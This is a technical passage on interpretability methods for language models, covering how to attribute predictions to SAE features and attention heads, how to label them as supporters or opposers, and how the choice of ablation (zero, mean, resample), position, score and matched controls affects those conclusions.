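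Relevance propagation avoids the extra runs. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula above but replaces the slope with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that works backwards from the output, dividing the score among the inputs of each layer. During the backward pass, RelP holds several quantities constant at their current values, including the divisor in layer normalisation, the attention weights, and part of each activation function (the non-linear step inside an MLP).

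GELU, the activation function GPT-2 uses, shows why this can help. It multiplies its input *z* by Φ(*z*), a factor that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At *z* = −1, the output is about −0.16 and the true gradient is about −0.08, so gradient times input gives +0.08, which has the wrong sign. If we hold Φ(*z*) constant, the coefficient is 0.16 and the product is −0.16, exactly the output. The constant factor is the slope of the straight line from zero to the current point, which is the right slope for predicting what happens when the input goes to zero.

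Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with exact interventions in eight models, using 100 pairs of sentences like the one about John and Mary. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the estimates' correlation with the exact results was 0.006 using the ordinary gradient and 0.956 using relevance propagation. The gain was smaller for attention outputs, plausibly because treating attention weights as constant leaves out any effect a component has by redirecting attention. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that work this way, by reducing later heads' attention to the wrong name.

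These correlations are for whole model components, and the evidence for SAE features is weaker. On grammar tasks in Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that relevance propagation selected sets of features about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison in Llama-3.1-8B. Relevance propagation did better in almost all settings, but only slightly for SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and not at all for SAEs trained on the residual stream. Its main advantage for ranking residual-stream features is therefore that it needs one backward pass instead of ten.

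### Hard cases for the word "opposing"

Even when a feature's contribution is computed exactly, whether it supports or opposes the prediction depends on the score used. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the logit of the predicted token and 2 to the logit of a rival token. The feature supports the prediction if the score is the predicted token's logit (+1), but opposes it if the score is the difference between the two logits (1 − 2 = −1). If the score instead compares the predicted token with a third token whose logit the feature doesn't change, the feature supports the prediction (1 − 0 = +1).

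The change in the predicted token's probability is also not enough to classify a feature as a supporter or an opposer. If the predicted token starts at 60%, the rival at 10% and all other tokens together at 30%, the feature raises the predicted token to 61% and the rival to 28%, so the odds between the two fall from 6 to about 2.2. If the rival instead starts at 30% and the others at 10%, the same feature lowers the predicted token from 60% to 41%. It is therefore best to name both tokens, for instance by saying that a feature supports "Sacramento" over "Albany". A different rival would require a new calculation, and some features could move between the supporting and opposing lists.

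With a reference of zero, an inactive feature is neither a supporter nor an opposer. But a model may well give a poor answer because a helpful feature failed to become active, and a list of active features will not include it. Researchers could use the bare gradient to look for such features and test them in a steering experiment.

In most SAEs, activations are never negative, so with a reference of zero the slope alone determines the sign of the contribution. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that the usual activation rules (ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK) all correspond to a constraint that favours few active features and forbids negative values. That constraint leads to the pairs of opposite features described earlier. The paper's alternative keeps the *k* activations with the largest absolute values, whether positive or negative, so the sign of the contribution also depends on the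 sign of the activation. In one of the paper's examples, a single feature has a positive activation on "man" and a negative one on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

A feature whose activation can be negative may support a prediction in one text and oppose it in another, even if its slope stays the same. Suppose the score is the logit of "king" minus the logit of "queen", and the slope is +0.5. An activation of +4 contributes +2 and supports "king", while an activation of −4 contributes −2 and opposes it. A ranking should therefore show the activation's sign next to the contribution. Sorting by activation should also use the absolute value, or the strongest negative activations would come last.

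The same issue can arise with an ordinary SAE, depending on how researchers measure activation. For simplicity, Dupre la Tour and Mossing ignore the encoder and project the whole vector onto the feature's decoder direction. This projection can be negative even when the SAE's own activations can't. Other features that point in a similar direction can also make it large.

Finally, opposing the prediction differs from opposing the right answer, because the model is sometimes wrong. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small correctly completed 79.7% of sentences like the one about John and Mary. In the rest, a feature that supports the model's prediction over the correct name opposes the right answer. Researchers who study errors often care more about the right answer, and they can use it as the first token in the score.

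### Attention heads that oppose the right answer

The best-known opposers are attention heads in GPT-2 small, not SAE features. The same idea applies to heads because a head also adds a vector to the residual stream, and a researcher can measure how that vector changes the score.

Wang and colleagues studied how the model completes sentences like the earlier one in which John gives Mary a book. The score was the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples. They replaced each attention head's output at the last position, one head at a time, with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. They passed the replacement only along routes that avoid other attention heads, so the result measured a fairly direct effect, though broader than what direct logit attribution measures because it includes the MLPs.

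Replacing any of three heads caused a large drop in the score. These heads attend to the correct name and copy it to the output, so Wang and colleagues call them name mover heads. Replacing head 7 of layer 10 or head 10 of layer 11 caused a large rise. These are the two heads that Zhang and Nanda later used to compare scores. They also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to, so Wang and colleagues call them negative name mover heads. Wang and colleagues only speculate about their purpose, suggesting that they might help the model hedge, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

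McDougall and colleagues studied head 7 of layer 10 on ordinary web text and found a more specific explanation for its behaviour, which they call copy suppression. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more probable.

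The researchers looked at the 5% of completions where the head had the greatest effect and sampled cases where removing it made the predictions worse. Of these, 80% met their criteria for copy suppression. They then deleted everything the head does except this mechanism, and 76.9% of its effect on the output remained. This is strong evidence that copy suppression is the head's main function, although the paper does not explain exactly when the mechanism becomes active or how strongly.

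Copy suppression lowers the model's average loss, so a component that opposes the right answer on one task can still make the model better overall. In the sentence about Mary and John, this head opposes the right answer because it suppresses words that have already appeared and that other heads promote, and the right name is one of them. After "All's fair in love and", the repeated word "love" is wrong, so the same head is a supporter if the score is the logit of "war" minus the logit of "love".

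## Ablation and the choice of what replaces a feature

A signed contribution predicts how the score would change if a feature's activation were set to a reference value. Ablation makes that change in the running model and measures the new score without using a gradient, but the result still depends on other choices. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists several that researchers often leave implicit, including the replacement value, the data it comes from and the measure of the output. Ablating a feature also requires choosing token positions. Any of these choices can change whether a feature appears to support or oppose the prediction.

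### One ablation, step by step

To ablate feature *i* at one token position, a researcher does the following:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the score *S* and the vector *x* at the SAE's layer.
2. Encode *x* to get the list of activations.
3. Decode that list and subtract the result from *x*, which gives the reconstruction error *e*.
4. Replace the activation *aᵢ* with the reference value *rᵢ* and leave the other activations alone.
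5. Decode the edited list and add *e* back.
6. Put the resulting vector in place of *x*, run the later layers and record the new score.
7. Subtract the old score from the new one.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) follows this procedure with a reference value of zero. Because every other term is the same before and after, the new vector and the measured effect are simply

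$$x' = x + (r_i - a_i)\,d_i, \qquad \Delta_i = S(x') - S(x)$$

Many researchers therefore skip the decoding and subtract *aᵢdᵢ* directly from the vector, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) does. With a TopK SAE, the edit has to come after the encoder selects its *k* features. If a researcher removes the feature earlier, the encoder selects the next-highest-ranked feature instead, and the experiment measures the effect of swapping one feature for the other.

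Removing a supporter gives a negative Δ, and removing an opposer gives a positive one. In the five-feature example, where every slope is constant, Δ equals the negative of the feature's signed contribution. Removing B takes the score from 2.5 to −0.5, so the rival becomes the more probable token. Removing D takes the score to 0, and removing E raises it to 4.5.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) reports a case from Gemma-2-9B. The model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Zeroing one feature raised this to 0.403, so the feature opposed the answer on this prompt. A statistical method that ranks features by how their activations vary with the output had placed it 23rd. Zeroing the method's top feature hardly changed the probability, although it changed the model's vectors four times as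 much as zeroing the 23rd-ranked feature did. The researchers chose this example after their main analyses, so it may not be typical.

### Why the reconstruction error stays in

If the edited reconstruction went into the model without the reconstruction error *e*, the model would lose both the feature and everything the SAE had failed to reconstruct. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes how such errors carry through to later layers and can change the output, which is why researchers add *e* back.

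Suppose the error in the five-feature example adds 1.5 to the score, so the untouched model's score is 4 instead of 2.5. The table compares each ablated run with the untouched model.

| Feature removed | Change with the error kept | Change with the error dropped |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.5 |
| B | −3 | −4.5 |
| C | +1 | −0.5 |
| D | −2.5 | −4 |
| E | +2 | +0.5 |

Dropping the error shifts every result by −1.5. Feature C, an opposer, now looks like a supporter, and so does A, which has no effect on the score. Even removing an inactive feature would appear to lower the score by 1.5. If the error opposed the prediction, the shift would be positive and weak supporters would look like opposers.

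Another way to avoid the shift is to leave the error out of both runs. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, does this for a network that recognises aircraft in photographs, comparing each ablated run with a run on the full reconstruction. The difference between the runs then isolates the feature's effect, but in a model that runs on reconstructed vectors, where the feature's slope may differ from its slope in the original model. This probably matters little for Sharma's SAE, which explains 99.8% of the variance, but it could matter a great deal for the language-model SAEs described earlier, which leave around a fifth unexplained.

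When several layers have SAEs, ablating an early feature also changes the vectors that reach the later SAEs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) computes each layer's error on the original prompt and keeps it fixed during the ablation. With nothing ablated, the model then gives exactly its original outputs.

If we keep the error *e* and it contains part of the concept that the feature represents, that part survives the ablation. A small effect therefore shows that the prediction depends little on the feature's share of the vector, but the model may still use the concept.

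### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation sets the activation to zero to measure how the score would change if the feature were absent. Mean ablation replaces the activation with the feature's average over a reference set of texts, which measures the effect of the activation being above or below its usual level. Resample ablation replaces it with the feature's activation on another, randomly chosen text, which measures how much the score depends on this prompt's value rather than one from another text. It needs many draws because each gives a different result.

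*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains how zero and mean ablation differ for attention heads by splitting a head's output into its reference mean and the deviation from that mean. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The paper uses zero ablation, but treats a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on the head when the head's output is removed completely.

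A common objection to replacing a feature with zero is that zero can be an abnormal value. This is a fair objection for attention heads, which rarely output exactly zero, and it also applies to images. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, studied networks that estimate from an ultrasound video how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. They filled the heart chamber with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the image instead of blacking it out, because the network might respond to the black patch itself.

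The objection is weaker for SAE features, since most of them are zero on most tokens. But zeroing a feature can still produce an unusual combination of activations. A text about Los Angeles normally activates both a Los Angeles feature and a California feature, so zeroing only one of them may give a vector that the model never produces by itself.

A feature's mean activation depends on the reference set. If a feature is active on 1% of tokens in general text, with an average activation of 5 when active, its overall mean is 0.05, and mean ablation is almost the same as zero ablation. On prompts chosen to resemble the one under study, the same feature may be active every time, with a mean near 5. The mean can also be a value the feature never takes, such as 5 for a feature whose activation is 0 on half the prompts and 10 on the other half.

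*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation for individual units of language models, measuring how much each reduced accuracy on grammar tests. In five model families with mean activations very close to zero, the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.988 to 0.999. It was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose mean activations are often clearly different from zero. These units are not SAE features, but the same reasoning suggests that the choice between zero and mean ablation matters most for features that are active nearly everywhere, and for narrow reference sets.

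Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on one scale. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with a version that had the opposite answer. In each model they identified one or two neurons that carried about half of the effect on the verdict. For a neuron with activation *a* on the statement and *a′* on its partner, a replacement value *v* has the dose

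$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, −1 gives it the partner's activation, and 0 puts it halfway between. Doses outside this range put the activation outside the range between the two natural values. If the activations are 6 and 2, zero ablation has a dose of −2, well past the partner's activation. Mean ablation with a mean of 4 has a dose of 0, which is ideal for removing the difference between the two statements. But if another pair has activations of 5 and 4.6, the same mean has a dose of −4, because the two natural values are so close together. In the experiments, mean ablation was neutral on average, but its doses reached 5.1 in absolute value.

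With resampling, the dose depends on which replacement is drawn. In a balanced set of statements, about half of random replacements come from statements with the same answer and change little. The other half come from statements with the opposite answer and have a dose near −1. A single resampled run is therefore close to useless for labelling one feature on one prompt.

The replacement can also change a ranking. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks GPT-2 small's attention heads by ablating them one at a time, and tests how well this ranking identifies backup heads, which contribute more once other heads are removed. The ranking's area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with the mean.

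### When the replacement flips the label

Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 on the prompt, a mean of 5 on similar prompts, and a constant slope of +1. On three of those prompts, its activations are 1, 4 and 10.

| Replacement | New activation | Change in the score | The feature looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 | a supporter |
| Mean | 5 | +3 | an opposer |
| Resample | 1, 4 or 10 | −1, +2 or +8 | either, depending on the draw |

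Both of the first two results are correct. If this is a sadness feature and the score is "sad" minus "happy", the sadness in the text makes "sad" more likely than it would be with no sadness. But the text has less sadness than similar texts, so "sad" is less likely than it usually is in those texts. The three resampled changes average +3, the same as the change from mean ablation, because the slope is constant and the three activations average 5. In a real model the slope varies, so the average resampled change can differ from the change under mean ablation.

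With a constant slope, the labels disagree whenever the activation is above zero but below the mean. This isn't rare, since many features will be below their average on any given prompt. Mean ablation can also assign an effect to a feature that isn't active. If the activation here were 0, mean ablation would raise the score by 5. This is useful for finding helpful features that failed to become active, but confusing in a list of the active features' effects.

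Using a paired prompt as the reference has a different limitation. Any feature with the same activation on both prompts gets an effect of exactly zero, however much the prediction depends on it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses this kind of reference. Across all layers, roughly 10,700 to 31,100 features per example differed between the two prompts, so only these could receive a nonzero estimate.

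Zero ablation seems the better default for sorting active SAE features into supporters and opposers, because "this feature supported the prediction" normally means that its presence raised the score. Mean ablation is better for explaining why a prompt gave a different result from similar prompts. The label should include the reference, for instance "supports 'sad' over 'happy', compared with the feature being absent".

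A 2026 forum post describes a disagreement of this kind in a small spare-time experiment. The author wanted to know which attention head in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B drives an SAE feature that responds to repeated words. Setting one head's output to zero cut the feature's activation by 57%, and the author had half drafted a write-up of this as a circuit. Replacing the head's output with its mean instead raised the activation by 7%, which overturned the claim. For a second feature and a different head, both methods lowered the activation by about 30%. The experiment covered only one layer of one model, so it cannot show how often the two methods disagree. It also ablated a head, for which zero is a less typical value than for an SAE feature.

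### Where to ablate

Ablating a feature only at the last token position misses anything it contributes from earlier positions through attention.

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, encountered this problem with versions of GPT-2 small and the sentences about John and Mary. Elimadi planned to zero each of the 100 features with the largest estimated effects, but 98 of them were inactive at the last position, so zeroing them there changed nothing. These features act mainly where the names appear. Elimadi then ablated each feature wherever it was active among the three name positions and the last one, and all 100 were active in at least one of these positions. On another task, completing a range of years, the last position was mostly sufficient, with only 14 to 21 of the top 100 features inactive there.

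The same problem occurs in other tasks. Guo and colleagues examined features that a statistical method had selected across eleven tasks. For about a third of these features in GPT-2 and two Gemma models, an estimate based only on the last position predicted little or no effect from ablation, while the gradient over all positions predicted a measurable one. Nearly all the features in that third were never active at the last position. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore informative only if the feature was active where the researcher removed it.

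To remove a feature from the whole prompt, a researcher subtracts its contribution at every position *t*:

$$x'_t = x_t - a_{i,t}\,d_i \quad \text{for every } t$$

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) ablates features in this way. Guo and colleagues do the same but leave out the first position, which also avoids the massive activations often found there.

A feature's total effect across positions can hide effects that cancel. Because the gradient differs between positions, a feature might add 2 to the score at the position of a name and subtract 1.5 at the last position. If these effects are additive, ablating the feature everywhere lowers the score by only 0.5, so it looks like a weak supporter. Ablating it at one position at a time would show that it strongly supports the prediction at the name and strongly opposes it at the last position.

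The effect of an ablation also depends on its scope in image models. Sharma's aircraft classifier divides a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, with one vector for each of the 49 locations. Sharma chose eight features with recognisable meanings, such as landing gear or cabin windows. Zeroing a feature only at the location where it was most active lowered the logit of the correct aircraft by an average of 0.007. Zeroing it at all 49 locations lowered the logit by 0.098, fourteen times as much, while zeroing random features had almost no effect. Most of the difference between one location and all 49 is probably because the network averages the vectors before classifying the image, which dilutes a change at a single location. Even the larger effect was small, and none of these ablations changed the predicted aircraft.

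Han and Kim found that the number of video frames altered could reverse a conclusion. Experts had traced the heart chamber in only two frames of each video, so the natural test was to replace the chamber in those two frames. For one of the two networks, this moved the estimate no more than replacing a control area of equal size elsewhere (0.0173 against 0.0182, on a scale from 0 to 1), suggesting that the network did not use the chamber. When they replaced the chamber in all 32 frames, the estimate moved twice as much as it did for the control area. The other 30 frames had been enough for the network to make its estimate. This experiment altered the input, not internal features, but removing a feature from only one token could give the same false negative if the feature is active on many.

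A reasonable order is to ablate a feature first at every position where it is active, then at single positions to find where the effect comes from.

### Effects without a sign

The score in these experiments has to be one that can move in both directions, which rules out the KL divergence for sorting features. If *p* gives the original probabilities and *q* the probabilities after ablation, the divergence is

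$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p_s \ln\frac{p_s}{q_s}$$

The KL divergence between the model's original and ablated output distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so removing a supporter and removing an opposer both increase it. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, each with a probability of 50%. Removing a supporter that contributes 1 to the logit difference changes the predicted token's probability to about 27%, while removing an equally strong opposer changes it to about 73%. The KL divergence is 0.12 in both cases.

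A gradient doesn't help, because the first-order estimate of the KL divergence is zero for every feature. Let *q*(ε) be the probabilities after moving the activation a fraction ε of the way to its reference value, so that *q*(0) = *p*. Then

$$\left.\frac{d}{d\varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -\sum_s \frac{p_s}{p_s}\, q_s'(0) = -\sum_s q_s'(0) = 0$$

The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0. The divergence is also at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its slope there is zero. Elimadi gives this as the reason for measuring the KL divergence with real ablations. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits, so a feature with half the effect on the logits produces about a quarter of the divergence. This makes weak features look weaker than they are.

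Other common measures also lose the sign. Han and Kim use the absolute change in the network's estimate, which can show that the network depends on the heart chamber but not whether the chamber raised or lowered the estimate. Accuracy can have a similar limitation. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* tests ablations only on examples that the model originally answered correctly, so accuracy starts at 100% and can only stay there or fall. This test can find features the model needs but not opposers, because removing an opposer would raise the logit difference but leave accuracy at 100%.

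## Testing supporters and opposers by ablation in both directions

If a signed ranking is right, removing the candidate supporters lowers the score and removing the candidate opposers raises it. Testing this takes three runs of the model: one with nothing removed, one without the supporters and one without the opposers.

The ranking also predicts the size of each change. If slopes are constant and the features don't affect each other, removing a set of features changes the score by the negative of their combined signed contributions:

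$$\Delta_{\mathrm{set}} = S_{\mathrm{ablated}} - S = -\sum_{i \in \mathrm{set}} c_i$$

In the five-feature example, with a starting score of 2.5, this gives the following results.

| Features removed | Change | New score | More probable token |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and D, the supporters | −5.5 | −3 | the rival, by a factor of about 20 |
| C and E, the opposers | +3 | 5.5 | the predicted token, by a factor of about 245 |
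| B, D and E, the three largest contributions | −3.5 | −1 | the rival, by a factor of about 2.7 |

The last row shows why a test in one direction is not enough. A researcher who removes the three largest contributions regardless of sign sees a large fall and may correctly conclude that the ranking found the important features. But E is an opposer, and the fall would be just as large if the ranking had called it a supporter.

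*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained a linear classifier to recognise actions from SAE features, then zeroed the features with the largest weights, whether positive or negative. Removing the top 50 lowered accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%, while removing 50 random features left it at 19.2%. Accuracy partly recovered when the top 100 were removed, which the paper attributes to interactions between positively and negatively weighted features. Ranking and removing the two groups separately would have allowed a check of this explanation.

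Testing a list as a whole can also hide a mistake. If the ranking wrongly listed C as a supporter, removing B, C and D together would still lower the score by 4.5. Only removing C by itself would reveal the error, so it is worth ablating features one at a time as well.

Both kinds of effect occur in real models. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) covers features in layer 9 of GPT-2 that respond to a particular name in sentences like the one about John and Mary. Removing one of these features at the last position lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average when its name was the right answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) tests a set of opposers, the negative name mover heads. Removing them raised the score by 2.27, but hardly at all when the name mover heads were also removed, because little was left for the negative heads to suppress. An opposer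 therefore needs to be tested in a run that still contains whatever it opposes.

### The argument from general damage

A fall in the score is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing a feature can disturb the model in ways that have nothing to do with what the feature represents. The argument has five steps:

1. Ablation can produce a vector that the model rarely or never produces by itself.
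2. The later layers learned to process normal vectors, so they work less well on an abnormal one.
3. A prediction that the model strongly favours usually depends on those layers working well, so disturbing them tends to lower its score.
4. Removing a feature with no particular role in the prediction can therefore lower the score too.
5. This kind of damage would not normally raise the score of a favoured prediction, so a rise is better evidence that the feature opposed it.

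Suppose that any ablation in the five-feature example costs the score 1 point, in addition to the feature's own effect.

| Feature removed | Own effect | Effect with damage | The feature looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | a supporter |
| B | −3 | −4 | a supporter |
| C | +1 | 0 | neutral |
| D | −2.5 | −3.5 | a supporter |
| E | +2 | +1 | an opposer |

Damage from ablation makes the neutral feature A look like a supporter and hides the weak opposer C. Ablating E still produces a rise, but a smaller one than it should. A, B and D would all pass a test that only required a fall, so a ranking could do well on that test even if it listed neutral features as supporters.

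There is some evidence that a model's answers are easy to suppress. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tried to replace a model's answer with another by suppressing features related to the original answer and amplifying features related to the new one. Random features, equal in number and spread over the same layers, suppressed the original answer nearly as often, with a gap of at most 25 percentage points in three of four subject areas. That gap isn't trivial, but it suggests that much of the suppression didn't depend on choosing the right features. With the related features and default settings, the most common outcome in every area (36% to 66% of cases) was that the original answer disappeared but the new one did not appear. The model often wrote something generic or incoherent instead.

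### How damage can raise a score

Step 5 of the argument holds only for predictions that the model already favours. Damage may make a model less certain, which would move every score towards zero. If an ablation shrinks scores by 20%, a score of 2.5 falls to 2, but a score of −2.5 rises to −2. Negative scores are common when researchers study errors and use the right answer as the first token. On such prompts, removing almost any feature could raise the score, as removing an opposer would.

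An abnormal internal state can also change what a component does. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the sentences about John and Mary in two ways. They either replaced the second mention of the repeated name with the other name or added random noise to that word's embedding. They then restored attention heads one at a time. Head 10 of layer 0 helps with this task, according to Wang and colleagues, but restoring it appeared to make performance worse under the noise, though not under the name swap. On normal prompts, the head attends from the second mention of the name to the first, which signals the repetition. The noise mostly destroyed this attention pattern, so the head was probably no longer performing its usual function.

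If the model clearly favoured the prediction before the ablation, a rise is therefore good evidence, though not proof, that the feature opposes it. Otherwise, the rise needs to be compared with the effects of ablating other features.

### Matched controls

A matched control measures how much an ablation changes the score regardless of which features it removes. The researcher picks a random set of other features, equal in number and similar in activation, and ablates them at the same positions with the same replacement value. Repeating this with many random sets gives an average change and a spread. The adjusted effect is then

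$$\Delta_{\mathrm{adjusted}} = \Delta_{\mathrm{set}} - \overline{\Delta}_{\mathrm{control}}$$

If the controls in the five-feature example lower the score by 1 on average, subtracting that change recovers each feature's own effect, so A is neutral again and C is an opposer. The subtraction also addresses the objection about unlikely answers, because damage that raises the score should raise it for the controls too. It works less well if some features cause more damage than others, so C, whose removal left the raw score unchanged, remains a less certain opposer than E.

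*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* compared each set of selected features with 20 control sets, matched on how often and how strongly their features are active. In one case, removing nine selected features lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing control features left it at 93.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0. General damage from removing features can therefore explain about 6 points of the 82-point drop. In all 12 combinations of task and SAE type, removing the selected features lowered accuracy more than removing the controls did on average.

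The number of controls limits how strong the evidence from one prompt can be. If the selected set were no different from the random ones, it would still have the lowest score of all 21 sets about one time in 21, or 5%. With only five controls, that would happen one time in six.

Matching the number of features and their activations does not guarantee that the ablations remove equally large vectors. Two features with activations of 3 add up to a vector of length 6 if their directions coincide, about 4.2 if they are perpendicular and 0 if they are opposite. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a control that deals with this. It adds random features one by one until the length of their combined vector is within a tolerance τ of the length for the selected features:

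$$\Big|\, \big\lVert \textstyle\sum_{j \in \mathrm{control}} a_j d_j \big\rVert - \big\lVert \sum_{i \in \mathrm{set}} a_i d_i \big\rVert \,\Big| \le \tau \,\big\lVert \textstyle\sum_{i \in \mathrm{set}} a_i d_i \big\rVert$$

This separates the effect of the choice of features from the effect of how much the ablation removes from the vector. It seems worth the extra work when the selected features have similar directions, as related features often do.

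### Room to move in both directions

The upper limit on probabilities also distorts a two-way test. Suppose the predicted token and its rival are the only possible tokens in the five-feature example. A score of 2.5 then gives the predicted token a probability of 92.4%. Removing the supporters lowers this to 4.7%, and removing the opposers raises it to 99.6%.

Ablating the supporters lowers the probability by 88 percentage points, while ablating the opposers raises it by only 7, so the supporters look about twelve times as strong. In logits, the changes are 5.5 and 3, a ratio of less than two. On the probability scale, the effect of ablating a real opposer might be indistinguishable from the effect of ablating its controls.

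### What each pattern of results supports

In the table, "lower" and "higher" mean the score ended clearly below or above those of the matched controls, and "same" means it ended among them.

| Supporters removed | Opposers removed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Higher | Both lists have the right direction for this prompt, score and reference value. |
| Lower | Same | There is evidence for the supporters only. |
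| Same | Higher | There is evidence for the opposers only. |
| Lower | Lower | Both lists matter, but the supposed opposers act as supporters. |
| Higher | Higher | Both lists matter, but the supposed supporters act as opposers. |
| Higher | Lower | Both lists have the wrong direction, perhaps because of a reversed subtraction. |
| Same | Same | There is no evidence for either list, even if the score fell both times. |

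If ablating a feature leaves the prediction unchanged, the feature may still be relevant, because another feature may have compensated for its removal. Ablation also sometimes changes the prediction in the opposite direction from the one the ranking implies. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), for example, the model needed features that directly lowered the logit of "Yes" in order to report a detection.

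If ablating the supporters weakens the prediction and ablating the opposers strengthens it, this shows only that each list as a whole has the predicted effect. Testing the order within each list requires comparing the effects of ablating individual features.

### Controls for single-token features

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses matched controls on a large scale to study features that respond mainly to one word and its variants, such as "Manhattan". These features make a convenient test because there is an obvious prediction that removing one should lower the logit of its own word.

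They ran each model on 4,096 passages of 128 tokens and removed each feature wherever it was active, excluding features active at fewer than five positions. For each feature, they chose five random controls from the same SAE with an average activation between half and twice its own. They measured the controls at the same positions and on the same word's logit. For each layer, they tested whether removing single-token features changed the logit more negatively than removing controls did, and corrected for the large number of tests.

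The difference was significant in 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE family. It was significant in all 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B, but in only 9 of 26 layers of Gemma-3-1B with one of its two SAE families. Activation strength does not explain the result, because in Gemma-2-2B, single-token features had larger effects than their controls even in the quarter of features with the weakest activations.

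Significant effects can be small. With one SAE family, the median change in the word's logit was −0.0024 in Gemma-2-2B, which would lower the word's probability by about a quarter of one percent of its value. In Llama-3.1-8B, the median was −0.37, which would lower the probability by about 31% if the word was unlikely to begin with and the other logits stayed the same.

The median change for the controls was between 0 and −0.0012, which suggests that removing one ordinary feature does very little general damage. Some of the zeros may not measure damage, though, because some controls may have been inactive at the tested positions, leaving nothing to remove. Matching a control's average activation when active does not rule this out.

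A second set of controls shows how much the results can depend on how the controls are matched. Cho and colleagues selected single-token features by how closely their decoder directions align with a word's input embedding, so this alignment might have produced the effect. They compared these features with the most closely aligned other features they could find, in nine layers of two models. The single-token features still had significantly larger effects in eight of the nine layers. But in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the average change was −1.91 for single-token features and −1.32 for the controls, so features that only point in a similar direction had more than two thirds of the effect. In layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, the figures were −0.475 and −0.035. Good matches were rare, so these controls probably understate the effect of direction.

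This experiment has two limits as evidence about supporters and opposers. First, when a feature is active on its own word, the score is the logit for that word appearing again immediately, which is usually unlikely. The result therefore shows that the feature promotes the word, not that it supported the token the model predicted. Second, the statistical test is one-sided and can detect only falls in the logit. In a check of 2,872 features in Llama-3.1-8B, removing the feature lowered the logit in 88.3% of cases. In the other 11.7%, the logit stayed the same or rose. Some of those features may be opposers, but the test cannot identify them.

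### An audit where the right answer is known

Researchers can also compare an ablation's effect on the target with its effect on everything else. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, did this in a toy model that compresses 32 artificial inputs into eight numbers and then tries to restore them. The model represents 22 of the inputs well and drops the other ten. Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on the eight numbers and matched each input to the SAE feature with the most similar decoder direction. The measure of success was

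$$\text{ablation specificity} = \frac{\text{fall in the target output}}{\text{average absolute change in the other outputs}}$$

A specificity near 1 means that the ablation affects the target about as much as anything else, as general damage would. The median specificity was about 169 for a well-trained TopK SAE with a *k* of 4 and exactly zero for a deliberately poor one with a *k* of 13.

In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features failed the test, all because they were never active in 500 samples that contained the matching input, so ablating them removed nothing. The abstract describes this as up to 77% of features that pass a standard similarity threshold (a cosine of 0.90), but only one of the 17 passed it. A later, more reproducible run gives a fairer figure. In that run, 3 of the 18 features that passed the threshold in the poor SAE (17%) were never active, compared with 2 of 22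 in the good SAE.

Bal therefore reports how often a feature was active alongside every ablation result.

A measured effect of zero can also come from pushing a feature in the wrong direction. The first version of Bal's steering test always pushed the matched feature in the positive direction, although the matching procedure had ignored signs. In one test case the feature had a weight of −0.82, so the push drove the target output below zero. The model's last step replaces negative values with zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0. Pushing in the other direction gave a positive effect, so a two-way test would have caught the mistake.

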